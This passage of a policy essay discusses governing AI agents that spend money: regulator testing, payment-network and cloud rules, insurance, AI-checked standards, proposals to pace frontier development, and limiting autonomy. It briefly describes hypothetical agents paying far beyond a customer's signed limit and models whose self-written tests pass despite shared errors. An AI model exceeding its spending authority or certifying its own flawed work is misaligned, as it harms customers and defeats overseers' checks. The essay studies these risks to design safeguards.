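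Firms also have difficulty with models they don't control. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* reports that respondents to the FCA's consultation on live testing raised concerns about the transparency of other companies' models. A bank may finish a six-month test in December and find in January that its supplier has changed the model. Albu reports that the FCA intends to keep assessing agent services as they change, which is more useful than approving them once.

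Working this closely with large banks could also lead the FCA to treat their habits as good practice. It has included some small firms, which helps. Publishing the tests that failed, without firms' names if necessary, would help more, because outsiders can't see how demanding a regulator was if it reports only successes.

The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with technology providers, financial firms and policymakers. The sprint would be a good place to agree on what a bank must do when an agent's payment request goes beyond the customer's signed limits.

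### Requirements in contracts

Payment networks have changed the behaviour of millions of shops without a new law. In August 2011 Visa announced that US merchants would bear the losses from some counterfeit cards if they hadn't installed chip-reading terminals. The rule took effect in October 2015. Visa reported that by the end of 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at merchants that had upgraded.

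The change was effective, but it took more than four years to arrive, and petrol stations had until 2021 to comply because new pumps were expensive. A private rule isn't always quicker than a statute. Rules for agents could arrive faster because most of the changes are in software.

A network could use the same method for agents. If an agent presented a signed mandate for £280 and the bank approved a payment of £4,800, the bank would bear the loss, while the seller would bear it if they had changed the order after the customer signed. Nobody would have to buy the tools, but those without them would bear the resulting losses. Visa and Mastercard already have schemes for agent payments, but there is little public evidence so far about who bears the losses under them.

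Cloud providers can act sooner because customers' programs run on their computers. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that users of its Azure cloud service would need proof of identity besides a password, and began enforcing this for its main administration pages in October. Customers with complex systems could ask for more time. A provider could similarly refuse to start a new agent without a named owner and an expiry date, and give existing agents a year to comply, though it couldn't tell whether the named owner was monitoring the agent.

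Insurers have a direct interest in good controls, but in 2026 some chose to cover less. In January, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, instead combines insurance for agents with a security standard and audits.

Insurers' main problem is a lack of data on accidents. If a serious mistake costs £10,000 and the chance of one is between 0.1 and 5 per cent a year, the fair annual premium is between £10 and £500. An insurer that can't narrow that range will charge too much, exclude the risk, or guess. Incident reporting would therefore make insurance a better governance tool, and insurers could speed up reporting by requiring it in their policies.

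Public buyers can require controls in their tenders without waiting for a general law. They could also try an agent on a small scale before signing a contract. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, praise Australia's GovAI platform, where public servants develop and test AI tools in controlled settings. A council that tested a purchasing agent this way could publish the results for other councils to use.

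Contract terms can produce paperwork without protecting anyone, as the certificate signed by Knight Capital's chief executive did. Nearly every vendor will answer yes to a questionnaire item such as "Do you enforce spending limits?" A payment network could instead send a £501 order against a £500 limit, without warning, and see whether it goes through. This test costs very little and would have exposed the vendor whose £500 limit existed only in the agent's instructions.

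The cost to small firms is a better objection. Suppose a vendor spends £2 million to build and audit the required controls. With 20,000 customers, it can recover the cost by charging each one £100, but with 200 it would have to charge £10,000. A strict requirement could leave a few large vendors in control of the market, and they might welcome it for that reason. Free reference versions of the controls and free automated tests would reduce the problem, so they should come before the requirement. Requirements could also vary with the money at stake, so that an agent with a £50 monthly spending limit needs far fewer checks than one that pays salaries.

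### Can AI help write and check the standards?

AI models could remove some of the delay. A model can summarise 600 comments on a draft, write working code for two rival protocols, and generate thousands of faulty permits to see which protocol wrongly accepts them. This could reduce months of work for a volunteer committee to days. Much of the remaining time is spent getting companies to agree, and AI helps less when they disagree because their interests differ.

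Faster drafting also creates more to check, and Dykstra's warning about software that certifies its own work applies here. If one model writes a standard, the code that implements it, and the tests for that code, the same misunderstanding may appear in all three, and the tests will pass despite the error.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each model misses 5 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 25 faults in every 10,000. If the second misses half of the faults that got past the first, both will miss 250. A standards body can measure this overlap by planting 100 known faults and counting how many both models miss. Two independent models should rarely both miss even one, so if they both miss three, they almost certainly share a weakness.

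Mathematical proof is stronger, because a small, well-tested program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. But a proof shows only that the software does what its specification requires. If the specification counts calendar months, as the shop's first limits did, software that allows £10,000 of spending under a 30-day grant can still be proved correct. Even with automatic checking, someone who understands what the owner wanted has to read the specification.

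Almeida and colleagues worry more broadly about the usual proposals for controlling AI agents, which add more automated systems for identity, registration and licensing. They think this steadily reduces the decisions left to people. They want people to set and record each agent's goals and to lead the audits.

This is good advice about goals and audits, and it fits the problem with specifications. Following it would be a mistake if it led firms to remove automatic limits, but Almeida and colleagues accept that automated systems have a place alongside laws and professional standards.

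### Would slowing AI development buy enough time?

If governance tools take years to develop and the use of AI agents doubles in months, another possibility is to slow the technology. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Other major developers supported the idea, but policymakers in different countries could not agree on how to respond, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

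In November Anthropic, acting on its own, postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training it.

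Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The effect is so small because the company's other research continues. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up for each new model:

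| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

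Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their results aren't independent confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model.

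The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticises the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the offer to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The comparison is fair if the purpose is to delay superintelligence. But Anthropic delayed its training run to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could help a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Lifland's figures don't measure this benefit.

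They do show how little one company can achieve by waiting. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival can use a six-week delay to catch up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement made in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, similarly says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

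Amodei still thinks that one company's example can spread. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Agent vendors could compete on safety in the same way if buyers could tell which spending limits worked. Buyers mostly can't do this now, so test results would have to be published first.

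In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training or using new frontier models, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to the whole industry. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland supports the testing and the evaluators but would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks safety will require many years, far longer than the US lead.

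That dispute matters a great deal for the largest risks from AI, but its outcome would make little difference to our shop. The ordering agent runs on a model that is already on sale, and delaying the training of the next one doesn't take any agent out of use. Even the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculate would be short next to the four years an internet standard can take.

Slowing deployment would help more. For example, payment networks could wait six months before letting agents pay new recipients without approval. If such payments would otherwise have doubled in that time, there would be about half as many when a proper tool was ready. The delay would hold back people who want to use agents now, including those who would use them safely, so it needs an end date and a specific tool that somebody is building in the meantime.

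### Withholding full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They grade AI systems by how much control people give up, from programs whose output has no effect on what happens next to agents that write and run their own code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow at each level, and that developers should not build systems at the last one. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

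The example is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but a weaker one about all agents, since some mistakes, such as a wrong order for paper cups, do little harm. The proposed line would also be hard to enforce. Coding agents already write and run their own code, usually within some limits, and a developer could call almost any limit a human constraint. In the 1970s, Senator Proxmire's proposed ban on new electronic payment systems had a similar problem with definitions.

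Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into preparing society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

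For agents, resilience would mean that a mistake does limited damage and somebody can put it right, even if nobody predicted which agent would fail or why. Suppliers could hold unusually large orders from agents for an hour before shipping them. Shops could have an ombudsman like the one bank customers already use, and a hospital could keep enough staff who can order medicines by hand in case it has to switch its agents off.

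The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Small businesses won't get an ombudsman within a doubling time of six months, and Kapoor and colleagues' own argument implies that institutions change slowly. Resilience also can't help with irreparable losses, such as the release of patients' records.

A workable rule would withhold autonomy from particular actions instead of from whole systems. An agent could act alone when people can easily reverse the action or when software outside the agent can cap the damage. The shop's agent could order cups and cancel a delivery by itself, but a person would have to change a supplier's bank details, because money sent to a thief's account rarely comes back. Vendors could make this the default in their next update, but they would lose some sales to less careful rivals. It would therefore be safer for a payment network or cloud provider to impose the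 rule on all vendors at once.
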